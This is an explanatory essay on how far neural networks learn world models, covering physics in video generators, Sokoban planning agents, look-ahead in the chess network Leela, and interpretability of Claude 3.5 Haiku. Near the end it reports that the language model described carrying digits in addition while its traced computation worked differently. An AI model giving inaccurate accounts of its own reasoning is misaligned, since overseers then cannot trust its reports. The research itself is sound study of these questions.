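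Ratings of how realistic a video looks, or how closely it matches a real one, reveal little about whether the generator learned physical laws. In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a frozen copy of the first frame scored better than all ten generators they tested on three standard measures of similarity to the correct video. A better test is to change one physical fact and check whether the motion changes accordingly, much as the devaluation experiments changed the value of one food.

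In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated two-dimensional scenes in which they could set each object's speed, mass and size, then tested them on values outside the training range. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) reports that even larger generators failed to extrapolate basic mechanics and imitated the closest training example. For example, a ball launched faster than any in training might travel at a speed the generator had seen before. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) reports that generators imitating in this way preserve an object's colour most readily, then its size, then velocity, then shape. These results look much more like habit than a learned law of motion.

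### Moon gravity and a swinging lamp

*PhysResponse* tested ten video generators, giving each an image and a text prompt that specified a value for gravity, friction or initial speed. To measure the gravity in a generated video, the researchers replayed the scene in a physics simulator with many different values and chose the one that best matched the motion. When one prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 metres per second squared, the motion in MiniMax-H3's video best matched a value of 11.8, which is above the Earth's 9.8. Across the ten generators, the correlation between the requested and recovered gravity was between −0.13 and 0.16, compared with 0.77 for correct simulated videos.

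The researchers also used pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome. In one pair, a fast book tips a can onto a shelf, while a slower one leaves it on the table. The best generator got both outcomes right in 42 percent of the cases that could be judged. MiniMax-H3 was right about 67 to 70 percent of the time on single scenes near such a turning point, but it got both scenes in a pair right only 19 to 23 percent of the time. This suggests that it often produced the same outcome for both.

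*Motion Without State* (2026) tests whether a ball's speed carries over from one part of its path to the next. It varies the drawn track or the obstacles while keeping the physical law and the starting point the same. In nine video generators, the shape of the track affected the ball's speed locally, but the effects did not add up as they would if the ball had a definite energy. For six generators, the researchers could also fit a rule to the ball's bounces off a single obstacle. Using that rule to predict the result of three bounces improved the predictions for only one of the six.

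Narrower training gives much better results. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six generators to a single system, a lamp hanging from a ceiling shaken by an earthquake. Before this training, none of the generators produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. The researchers trained them on 5,206 simulated videos, without penalizing them for breaking physical laws. When the shaking was halved, replaced or stopped midway through a test, the best generator, Alibaba's Wan, responded accurately in 60 of 63 cases.

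The most demanding test uses a subtle property of pendulums, which swing more slowly when they swing wide:

T ≈ T₀ (1 + θ₀² / 16)

T₀ is the period of a very small swing and θ₀ is the largest angle, in radians. The period is about 7 percent longer for a swing of 60 degrees than for one of 10 degrees. This effect was barely visible in the training videos, where it and the other nonlinear effects together accounted for 0.74 percent of the squared displacement of the swing. Five of the six generators still came closer to the true behaviour than to that of an idealised pendulum with a constant period.

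They did so when given two seconds of a correct swing to continue. From only a still image of a lamp held at 60 degrees, Wan alone reproduced the effect, in three of four runs. Tencent's Hunyuan left the lamp hanging motionless at an angle, yet after two seconds of real motion it continued the swing with the correct, longer period. Hunyuan had learned how the lamp moves but could not work out from one picture that it was about to swing, much as the Manhattan network had learned the streets but lost track of where the taxi was.

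These results are compatible with the poor ones. Li, Wang and colleagues trained their generators on thousands of videos of one kind of object under one kind of gravity, while *PhysResponse* asked general-purpose generators to change gravity to match a number in a prompt. A generator might handle ordinary gravity well without having learned how that number should affect the motion. Training can partly teach this. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on simulated videos with known physical values, its errors fell, even for kinds of interaction left out of the training.

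A generator may also contain more physical information than its videos show. Esmati and colleagues ran three generators in reverse, from a real video back to noise, and recorded their activations. Linear probes on these activations distinguished possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing, with up to 81 percent accuracy. Probes on the compressed video that enters the generator did no better than chance. The generator therefore computes something that separates the two kinds of video, but it may be closer to a measure of unfamiliarity than to a physical law. The researchers also added noise to each layer in turn. The layers where noise reduced plausibility most were mostly not those where the probes worked best. Because noise disrupts everything a layer does, this test does not show that the generator uses the information the probes found.

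### Whether a model draws conclusions from what it has seen

Accurate predictions of motion in familiar scenes don't show whether a model connects one fact about its world to another. For example, a model that has seen that a step to the left leads from the door to the window should be able to infer that a step to the right leads back. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) defines understanding as learning constraints like this one and using them to infer facts the model has never seen.

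They built small artificial worlds with 1,024 states, in which each action leads from every state to another. The layout was random except for one rule, such as "left undoes right" or "the order of two actions does not matter". They left out 5 percent of the transitions, all of which could be deduced from the rest using the rule. A model could therefore get them right only by luck or by applying the rule, which it was not told.

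The researchers compared two ways of training on the same paths. In next-state training, the model receives the true state after every action and predicts the next one. In what they call compositional training, it receives only the starting state and the actions, and predicts the later states from those. The table gives accuracy on the missing facts, including in two more realistic settings.

| Setting and rule | States in between shown | States in between hidden |
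|---|---|---|
| Artificial worlds, average of three rules | chance level | 96% |
| Views inside a virtual house, one step undoes another | 50% | 83% |
| Views inside a virtual house, order of steps does not matter | 51% | 93% |
| Language models, a parent's parent is a grandparent | about 1% | 73% |

In the artificial worlds, the models trained with visible states correctly predicted every transition in their training data. Larger models, larger worlds and longer training did not improve their accuracy on transitions missing from that data. When they were wrong, they usually gave the state that a different action would have led to, as if left and right were the same.

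The models of the virtual house are fully separate models, since they predict the next image from an image and an action. Trained in the usual way, they scored only slightly better than a crude method that shifts the pixels of the current view. That method was right 41 percent of the time for reversed steps and 44 percent for reordered ones. When the models had to predict the location rather than its appearance, they did no better than chance, while those trained with hidden states reached 94 and 98 percent. Building a separate model to predict an environment therefore does not ensure that its predictions describe one consistent place.

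This difference in training may help explain the earlier cases. The orbit network received the true position at every step, while the Othello and taxi networks received only moves and had to infer the state of the board or the taxi's street corner. But the taxi networks trained on shortest routes also had to infer the corner and still formed poor maps, so hiding the states is not enough on its own to produce an accurate model.

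Hidden states did not help with every rule either. No model learned that repeating an action a fixed number of times leads back to the start, as four quarter turns do. Language models failed to infer that someone's parent has that person as a child. A further experiment with artificial family trees suggests this is because some parents have more than one child. A model got 99 percent of the missing facts right when every parent had one child, but 63 percent when one parent in ten had two.

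Accuracy also fell when a missing fact depended on other missing facts. In worlds where the order of actions made no difference, a model trained on paths of two actions got 95 percent of facts right when they followed directly from its training data, 49 percent when it first had to infer one layer of other missing facts, and 15 percent when it had to infer two. Training on paths of four actions raised accuracy with one layer to 95 percent, but accuracy on the longest chains of inference levelled off at roughly 20 percent.

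## A Sokoban agent that plans without a built-in model

The orbit network and the video generators only had to predict, but an agent also has to act. A model should help an agent most when its mistakes cannot be undone, and the puzzle game Sokoban has many such mistakes. The player walks around a small walled grid and must get every box onto a target square. Stepping into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free, but the player can never pull a box. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and unless the corner is a target, the player has lost the level, though they may not notice until much later. Memorised solutions are of little use because researchers generate hundreds of thousands of levels and test agents on new ones.

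### Two designs for a game player

The obvious design gives the agent a model and a procedure for searching it. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, did this with MuZero, which consists of three learned functions:

s⁰ = h(observations so far)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns what the agent has seen into a list of numbers, the hidden state s⁰. The function g takes a hidden state and an imagined action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state, so it serves as a transition function. The function f takes a hidden state and predicts which moves are promising (p) and how much reward is still to come (v). MuZero uses g to run 800 simulations before each move in a board game, and it favours the move that the simulations most often began with.

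Training compares the model's predictions with what happened over the next few real steps, and penalises errors only in the reward, the value and the choice of move. The hidden state does not have to match the real board or contain enough information to redraw the screen. If clouds drift across the background of a video game without affecting the score, the model can leave them out. MuZero nevertheless matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi, without being given the rules that AlphaZero had. Training the model to predict the observations as well made it slightly more accurate but did not change its behaviour in any important way, according to *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020). MuZero therefore has a separate model, which is explicit in the first sense set out earlier, but its training does not guarantee that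 anyone could decode the environment's state from that model.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) describes a Sokoban agent with no built-in model of the game. The agent, called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is a recurrent network, which means that it carries its activations over from one move to the next. Its best-known version has three layers and runs through them three times before every move. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them from the numbers for that square and its immediate neighbours. The training is model-free, meaning that the network learns to choose moves and estimate future reward, but no part of it is trained to predict the next board.

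After a billion steps of training, this agent solved 99 percent of new Sokoban levels. A design that ran simulations through a model solved 84 percent, and two whose structure imitated planning algorithms solved 56 and 57 percent. The agent had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5 percent on levels with seven. Making it process the starting picture a few more times before its first move raised its success rate on harder levels by about 5 percent.

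Guez and colleagues chose to define planning by such behaviour, and asked whether a definition should exclude a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly. A critic can answer that a large enough collection of habits might behave the same way, and settling that requires looking inside the network.

### Three conditions and two probes

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC agent and set three conditions for calling it a planner. The agent must form plans (sequences of possible future actions), it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does.

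Unlike Othello-GPT, the Sokoban agent sees the whole board at every step, so Bush and colleagues searched its activations for information about the future rather than the board's current state. They trained linear probes to predict two things about each square. The first was whether the agent would later step onto it and, if so, from which direction. The second was whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, which way. In each case, the possible answers were up, down, left, right and never.

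The simplest probes received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for the square in question. The researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board as a baseline, and it did far worse. If the probes could work out the solution themselves, the baseline would have done well too. Giving the probes data from the eight surrounding squares helped the baseline considerably but barely helped the probes on the network, which suggests that the network stores each part of its plan at the square it concerns.

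The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop over the first few moves of specially designed levels. Some grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target until they met a box, and several often grew at once. In one level, the first route ran down a corridor where the agent could not get behind the box to push it round the bend. A longer route replaced it within a few rounds of computation. In other levels, two boxes started with routes to the same target, and one route then switched to a free target.

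This is the evidence for the second condition, evaluation, and it is weaker than the rest. It consists of a few illustrated levels for each pattern, and we can't tell from them what calculation makes a route vanish when it is blocked.

### A box in front of a corridor

A further experiment measures how the plan develops. For example, a room might have a single gap in its right-hand wall, with a target square in the gap. One box is in the room, directly in front of the gap, and the agent is on the opposite side of the box. Behind the gap, a corridor one square wide leads to a dead end, where a second box is one push away from a second target.

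If the agent takes one step to the right, it pushes the first box onto the target in the gap and earns a reward, but the box then blocks the corridor. The agent can only push it deeper, so it can never reach the second box. To win, the agent must walk round to the top of the first box and push it down out of the way, go through the gap, push the second box onto its target, come back, and push the first box up and then right, into the gap.

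Bush and colleagues tested the agent on levels like this one with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. It solved at least half of the levels with 2-square corridors without any extra waiting. To solve at least half of the levels with 6, 10 and 14 squares, it needed one, two and three extra steps of waiting. In the illustrated levels with the longest corridors, the decoded plan at first has the agent step straight into the box. While the agent waits, its planned path grows backward from the far end of the corridor, and when the path reaches the gap, the first move changes. A habit of pushing any box that stands next to a target would explain the initial mistake, but not why the agent needs more time to correct it when the corridor is longer.

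The agent also learned to gain this time on its own. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) noticed that their DRC agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began within the first five moves. These early circles were about 75 percent rarer when the agent was first made to wait for six steps. The decoded plan also improved faster during circles than at comparable moments in other games. When the researchers retrained the agent with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it replaced much of the circling with standing still.

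### Edits to the plan

To test the third condition, Bush and colleagues changed the plan and watched what the agent did. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one that also worked. They then added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares along the short route. At the square where the long route began, they added the direction for that route's first step. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random directions of similar size.

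| Edit | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets of random numbers. Almost any disturbance along the short route may sometimes make the agent leave it. The clearest result is therefore for boxes in the third layer, where edits to the plan usually worked and random edits almost never did.

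These levels were built to offer a convenient alternative. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues made similar edits at ordinary moments in hard levels, and the box moved as the edit specified 49 percent of the time. The figure rose to 82.5 percent when they tried all three of the box's other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious dead end. Edits to the agent's own path worked only 7 percent of the time on the first measure and 21 percent on the second. The table shows success rates of 90 percent and more for path edits, but Bush and colleagues made those edits where the agent was free to walk. In hard levels, it spends much of its time pushing boxes, and the plan for the boxes then seems to determine where it goes.

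The agent tended to ignore box edits that would have pushed a box somewhere it could not get out of. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that some of these edits failed because they changed only one square and left the rest of the old plan in place. But an agent that executed whatever its plan contained at the current square would have made the bad pushes.

Bush and colleagues also examined the agent at 50 points early in its training. The better the probes could read its plans, the more additional levels it solved when given five steps to wait. This is weaker evidence than the edits, because two abilities that both improve with training will tend to correlate even if neither depends on the other. But it counts against the idea that the agent first learned to benefit from waiting in some other way and acquired its plans later.

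### How the network builds a route

Probes can show that a plan is present, but not how the network produces it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of this process to the weights of the network from the 2024 study. The network stores 96 numbers for each square of the board, and a channel is one of these numbers taken across all the squares. In 59 of the 96 channels, the values showed future paths. One channel, for example, was high at squares from which the agent would later push a box to the right. Wiping the memory of these 59 channels at each step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while wiping the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 percent.

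Small grids of weights extend the paths. For one row of the board, and without most of the network's machinery, the rule for pushes to the right is roughly

R(x) ← R(x) + a · R(x − 1) + b · R(x + 1) − obstacle(x)

where R(x) is the strength of the "push right" signal at square x, and a and b are positive weights. Suppose a box stands on square 1 and a target on square 5. The network starts with a signal at square 1, because a box is there, and one at square 4, from which a push would put a box on the target. The term with a carries the first signal forward to square 2, the term with b carries the second back to square 3, and the route is complete. If there is a wall on square 3, the signal there turns negative. The same term with b then carries the negative value back to squares 2 and 1 and erases the route from its blocked end. Weaker weights turn corners by passing a signal from one direction's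 channel to another's. When two routes lead away from the same box, their signals suppress each other until the stronger one remains. After the researchers removed the weights responsible for this, both routes stayed active.

This confirms most of what Bush and colleagues inferred from pictures of the plan. Routes grow from both ends, and the network drops blocked ones. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the same components in four more networks trained from different starting points. The two groups trained their agents separately but are not wholly independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three papers.

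The network evaluates plans only crudely. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search in the usual sense of generating several plans and picking the one with the highest predicted value. They found no value attached to each plan. The later analysis found rival routes present at the same time and a mechanism for choosing between them, but the signals do not measure route length, even though every step reduces the reward. The network tends to choose the shorter route because that route connects box and target first. By exploiting this, the researchers got the agent to take the longer of two paths. The network therefore rejects routes that cannot work and has a bias towards short ones, which meets Bush and colleagues' second condition only on a generous reading.

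### Heuristics for a small grid

A sceptic could still say that spreading signals from boxes and targets is just an elaborate heuristic for one game on one small board, and some results support that. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's last stage, which accepts only the original ten-by-ten boards, with probes that work at any size. The altered agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 that fitted within the original limits. On simple but long zigzag corridors, it solved every level up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however long it waited.

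The agent also adapts to some changes to the board better than others. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route in the middle of a level, the plan changed to go around it in all five of their examples. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the plan changed in three examples and stayed the same in the other two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop working on them. The agent could see the new route, unlike a driver who knows the street map but hasn't been told that a new bridge has opened.

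The network may fail on large boards because its signals fade over long distances. That would also explain why it solved a level of 40 by 40 squares after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. A weak position signal similarly explained many of the Manhattan network's impossible turns. One level that the network solved only after researchers adjusted it is weak evidence, but it suggests that the rule itself is not confined to small boards.

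The rule also differs in kind from Othello-GPT's many rules for particular squares. The Sokoban network applies the same few operations everywhere and repeats them until a route appears, so it can handle layouts it has never met. This is closer to an algorithm than to a bag of heuristics, but the designers deserve part of the credit. Updating every square by the same local rule is built into the DRC, and it happens to suit a game in which a push affects only neighbouring squares. When Guez and colleagues used a recurrent network without this grid layout, it solved 74 percent of levels and gained nothing comparable from extra waiting. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man, and say that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment is still unknown. (Other researchers have found look-ahead in the chess network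 Leela.)

### The agent's own plan and the rules of the game

Planning a route is also less than having a model of the game. Both of Bush and colleagues' probes predict what will happen given what this agent is going to do, so they do not cover pushes it does not plan to make. A network could encode everything they test for without representing what would happen if someone pushed a box the other way. The successor representation has the same limitation. Researchers avoided this problem with the Manhattan network by training probes on the streets the taxi did not take.

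The weights are better evidence on this point. The rule that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right holds at every square, whether or not the current plan uses it, and walls block it. Taufeeque and colleagues call this part of a transition model, which seems the right description. It covers where a box goes and what stops it. It does not amount to a simulation that could take any position and any move and return the complete next board. Bush and colleagues go further and suggest that the network's stored plans can be seen as an "implicit" model of the environment, because they represent future actions and the relevant consequences. In the terms used earlier, the agent has no separate model, but its plan is decodable and causally used, and its weights contain some of the dynamics. (A theorem about general agents asks what an observer could infer about the environment from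 an agent's choices alone.)

A separate model does not guarantee the more general kind of knowledge either. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained MuZero on two simple control tasks and the video game Breakout, then used its model to predict the rewards that various ways of playing would earn. The predictions got worse as the way of playing moved further from MuZero's own, because the model had learned from MuZero's own games. This limited how much MuZero could improve its play by planning with the model. The problem is smaller in normal use, because the search concentrates on moves that MuZero's policy already favours, where the model is most accurate.

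## The chess network Leela: correct look-ahead overruled by learned preferences

Edits to the Sokoban agent's plan often changed what the agent did. The network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero also works out moves in advance, but in thousands of positions its final choice differs from a solution its earlier layers favoured.

### A network that imitates a search

The full engine combines this network with a search. For any position s, the network gives each legal move a probability, P, and estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search then explores a tree of possible continuations. At each position in the tree, it follows the move a with the highest value of

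Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N(s) is the total for all moves from that position, Q(s, a) is the average result of trying the move, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The search therefore starts with moves the network favours and shifts towards those that turn out well. Training adjusts the network's probabilities to match the search's final counts. If the search tried a move 80 times out of 100, for example, the network should give it a probability of 0.8.

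The version in these studies learned from searches that an earlier model had run. The researchers switched the search off and studied the network alone, which still plays far better than most amateurs. Unlike the chess networks trained on lists of moves, Leela receives the board as input, so it certainly has the state. Researchers still need to test whether it works out the consequences of a move. The network has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for a future move in the activations for the squares it involves.

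### Signs of the third move

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning first move. To exclude positions that simple rules could solve, they discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10 percent. They kept the remaining puzzles only if Leela gave every one of those moves at least 50 percent and the opponent's reply was easy to predict, which left about 22,500. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4, the third move counting both players.

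For each puzzle, the researchers made a nearly identical position by adding or removing a pawn or moving one piece. They chose changes that made Leela abandon the winning move but hardly affected the smaller network. They then ran Leela on the original position while replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the winning move became less likely, the original activations for that square had carried information Leela needed.

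The researchers measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. At layer 10, replacing the activations for the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50 to 13 percent. For comparison, they found the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands. Replacing its activations lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a probability from 50 to about 37 percent.

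Components of the network called attention heads copy information between squares. One head often copies it from the third move's landing square to the first move's. When the researchers set this link to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 links together. Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers blocked these heads from carrying information away from the third move's landing square, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases. The network therefore seems to compute what a piece could do after it lands. A simple probe also predicted the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on an untrained copy of the network.

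Leela's policy network has no separate model of chess, but these future moves can be decoded from it and causally affect its choice of move. The evidence comes from puzzles selected to require look-ahead, and is strongest when the opponent immediately captures the piece that has just moved. That happened in 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent before selection. In the remaining puzzles, the single link mattered less than the other 4,095 combined. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so they did not test whether the network compares alternatives.

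*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and did poorly on the seventh, though still better than on an untrained network. The importance of the fifth move's square varied greatly with the pattern of captures. The network used the same attention head for moves at different depths when the pattern was the same, so it seems to have learned something more general than a separate rule for each depth.

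Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which Leela was split between two good lines of play. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other, as we would expect if the network compares the two lines. But the network used partly different heads for checkmates and for other tactics. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A set of tactical routines, each reusable at several depths, would fit the results about as well as a general procedure for simulating the game.

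### Reading the preferred move at each layer

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025; since revised) examines what happens between the network's look-ahead and its final choice of move. Each layer adds its contribution to a running total, which an output stage turns into move probabilities. To find the network's preferred move after a given layer, the researchers set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the steps that rescale the total, and ran the output stage as usual. This method uses no trained probe that could have learned to find the right move itself.

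They checked that these readings made sense by having the layers play one another. The rating rose from 609 after layer 0 to 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the complete network. The early preferences resembled a beginner's rules of thumb. In one puzzle, the network first favoured queen moves, then captures, then checks, and chose the correct knight sacrifice only at the end.

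In other puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first in an earlier layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using Jenner and colleagues' filter, they found 8,648 of them and 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if the complete network could continue the winning line, giving more than 50 percent probability to each of the player's later moves after the correct earlier moves had been played.

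The solution ended in checkmate in 45.6 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and about half of those were mates in two. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent, and in 68.3 percent the network chose a quiet move instead.

### A rook sacrifice that lost to a king move

In one forgotten puzzle, White's rook is on g3, between White's queen on f2 and Black's queen on h4. White wins by taking on g7 with the rook, which gives check and opens the line between the queens. Black must answer the check and can capture the rook, but White's queen then takes Black's queen. The table follows this move and two others through the network.

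| White's move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes g7 (wins) | 53% | 65% | 83% | 81% | 51% | 32% |
| Queen takes a7 | 27% | 30% | 15% | 8% | 2% | 0.3% |
| King to f1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 6% | 30% | 53% |

By layer 10, the network has largely dropped the queen's capture, which leaves the rook undefended, and strongly favours the winning move, the rook capture. In the last few layers, it switches to a losing king move that it had previously given little weight. When the researchers gave the network the position after each move, it estimated that White had a 99.5 percent chance of winning after the rook capture and a 91 percent chance of losing after the king move.

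The table also shows why a correct move in an early layer is weak evidence of look-ahead. The rook capture already had 53 percent at layer 0, well before the layers where researchers have found look-ahead. A crude preference for captures and checks could explain that, since most solutions in the forgotten set start with one or the other. Every layer also gives another chance to pick the right move by luck.

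Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square was again unusually important in the middle and later layers. Removing the link from that square to the first move's landing square lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In 61.6 percent of the puzzles, that link mattered more than the head's other links combined. Probes identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles.

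These results show that look-ahead was still working in the forgotten puzzles as a group, but not that it produced every correct move in the earlier layers. The researchers also removed the link in the forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was detectable and the correct move was still ahead at layer 13. The correct move lost its lead in only 29.9 percent of them. In the rest, other links or simpler preferences were enough to keep it ahead.

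The reversal often comes very late. In 63.4 percent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still the network's top choice after the last exchange of information between squares, and the final processing step displaced it.

### Steering against safe play

The pattern of sacrifices lost to quiet moves suggested that the last layers favour safety. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed formulas from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish that score features of a position, such as the safety of a player's king. For a feature c, they calculated each layer's preference as

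preference for c = Σ π(m) [ c(after m) − c(before m) ]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and the sum runs over all legal moves. Suppose a layer gives 70 percent to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 30 percent to one that lowers it by 40. Its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 2. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent. Later layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

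The researchers then used ordinary positions, not the puzzles, to compute changes to the activations that would weaken or strengthen each preference. The most effective change, at layer 13, weakened the preference for reducing the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7 percent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and failed 129 it had solved. Changes in random directions helped far less.

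This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but the recovery rate probably overstates how often the network recovered a solution it had already worked out. Puzzle solutions tend to be bold moves, so making the network bolder should help even where no layer had found the solution, and the same change did solve 34.4 percent of such puzzles in the general set. It recovered 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles in that set, nearly twice the rate, which suggests that the earlier solution did matter. Sandmann and colleagues have not traced how the network implements the preference. They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks but tested the causes in only one.

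When the researchers ran the search from Leela's training on every forgotten puzzle, an average of 93.1 percent of its visits went to the correct move. Had these positions come up in training, the network would therefore have learned to play the solution. It evidently learned to prefer safe moves from other positions, where they are usually better. The last layer does much more good than harm overall, since without it the network's rating drops by about 600 points. The full engine can also recover from the error, because a winning move builds up a high Q once the search tries it, but a low starting probability makes this take longer.

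### How far this resembles a habit

An overtrained rat may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, even if it still knows what the lever delivers. Leela's case is partly similar, because a tendency that usually works can override a correct calculation of what will happen without erasing it.

But Leela's preference for safety only partly resembles a habit, and "learned bias" describes it better. Reward strengthens a habit directly, whereas Leela's policy learned by imitating the results of searches. A habit also links a specific situation to a specific response, while a preference for safety can favour a king move in one position and a rook move in another. Most importantly, nobody has shown that this preference is insensitive to outcomes, which is what outcome devaluation tests in animals. Sandmann and colleagues weakened the preference and left the value of every outcome unchanged.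 The preference may even depend on predicted outcomes, since a threat is something the opponent could do next.

### What a wrong move does and doesn't show

In many of the forgotten mates in two, Leela looks far enough ahead to find the mate, but someone who recorded only its moves would probably conclude that it can't. The Manhattan network's impossible turns were misleading in a similar way, but that network had lost track of the taxi's position. Leela has the exact position and can still play a different move from the solution it has computed. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the knowledge needed for the right one.

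Finding the knowledge inside a network is also not enough to predict what the network will do. In one forgotten mate in two, the correct queen sacrifice had a probability of 88 percent at layer 12 but only 5.8 percent in the final output. Removing the link from the third move's square lowered the final figure to 1.0 percent. The look-ahead therefore raised the sacrifice's probability, but the network ranked a different move first with or without it.

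Having the network evaluate positions instead of choosing a move can reveal such knowledge without access to the activations. In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, the network rated its chance of winning higher after the correct move than after the move it had chosen. This task is easier, because the tester makes the first move and supplies the resulting board. It still distinguishes a network that cannot recognise a winning position from one that recognises it but doesn't choose the move that leads there.

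## Language models: what they compute, what they say and what they can apply

Researchers can ask a language model to explain its behavior, which they can't do with the chess program Leela, and compare its answers with what it computes. The two often differ. A model may describe a method it didn't use, or define a concept correctly and then misapply it. It may also fail to use information that its activations contain.

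### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a more readable network to stand in for part of the model. Few of this network's 30 million features are active at once, and many respond to a recognisable concept. The researchers traced how features influenced one another on a given prompt, then checked the result by suppressing or activating the same features in the original model.

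When the model added 36 and 59, two paths worked in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, with features for "near 36" and "near 60" leading to one for "the sum is near 92". The other handled the last digit, where a 6 and a 9 led to "the sum ends in 5". Neither path carried a 1 from one column to the next. The rough estimate and the exact last digit were enough to find the answer, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. Between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 does.

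The researchers then asked the model how it had found the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process during training.

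The model's reply describes a correct way to add, but not the way this model added. A system can therefore report a valid model of a task without using it to do the task. This is a single example, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found related mechanisms in other language models in 2024. Each neuron they identified responds to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as one number falling within a certain range, and makes answers that fit the pattern more likely. Together these neurons accounted for most of the models' accuracy, and the researchers called them a "bag of heuristics". These heuristics resemble the many local rules that compute the board in Othello-GPT.

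Claude 3.5 Haiku, though, can apply at least one such rule wherever a text calls for that addition, not only in explicit sums. The rule covers only numbers ending in 6 and 9, but its feature was also active on tables of astronomical measurements and on academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, so its year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

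### A rhyme chosen before the line

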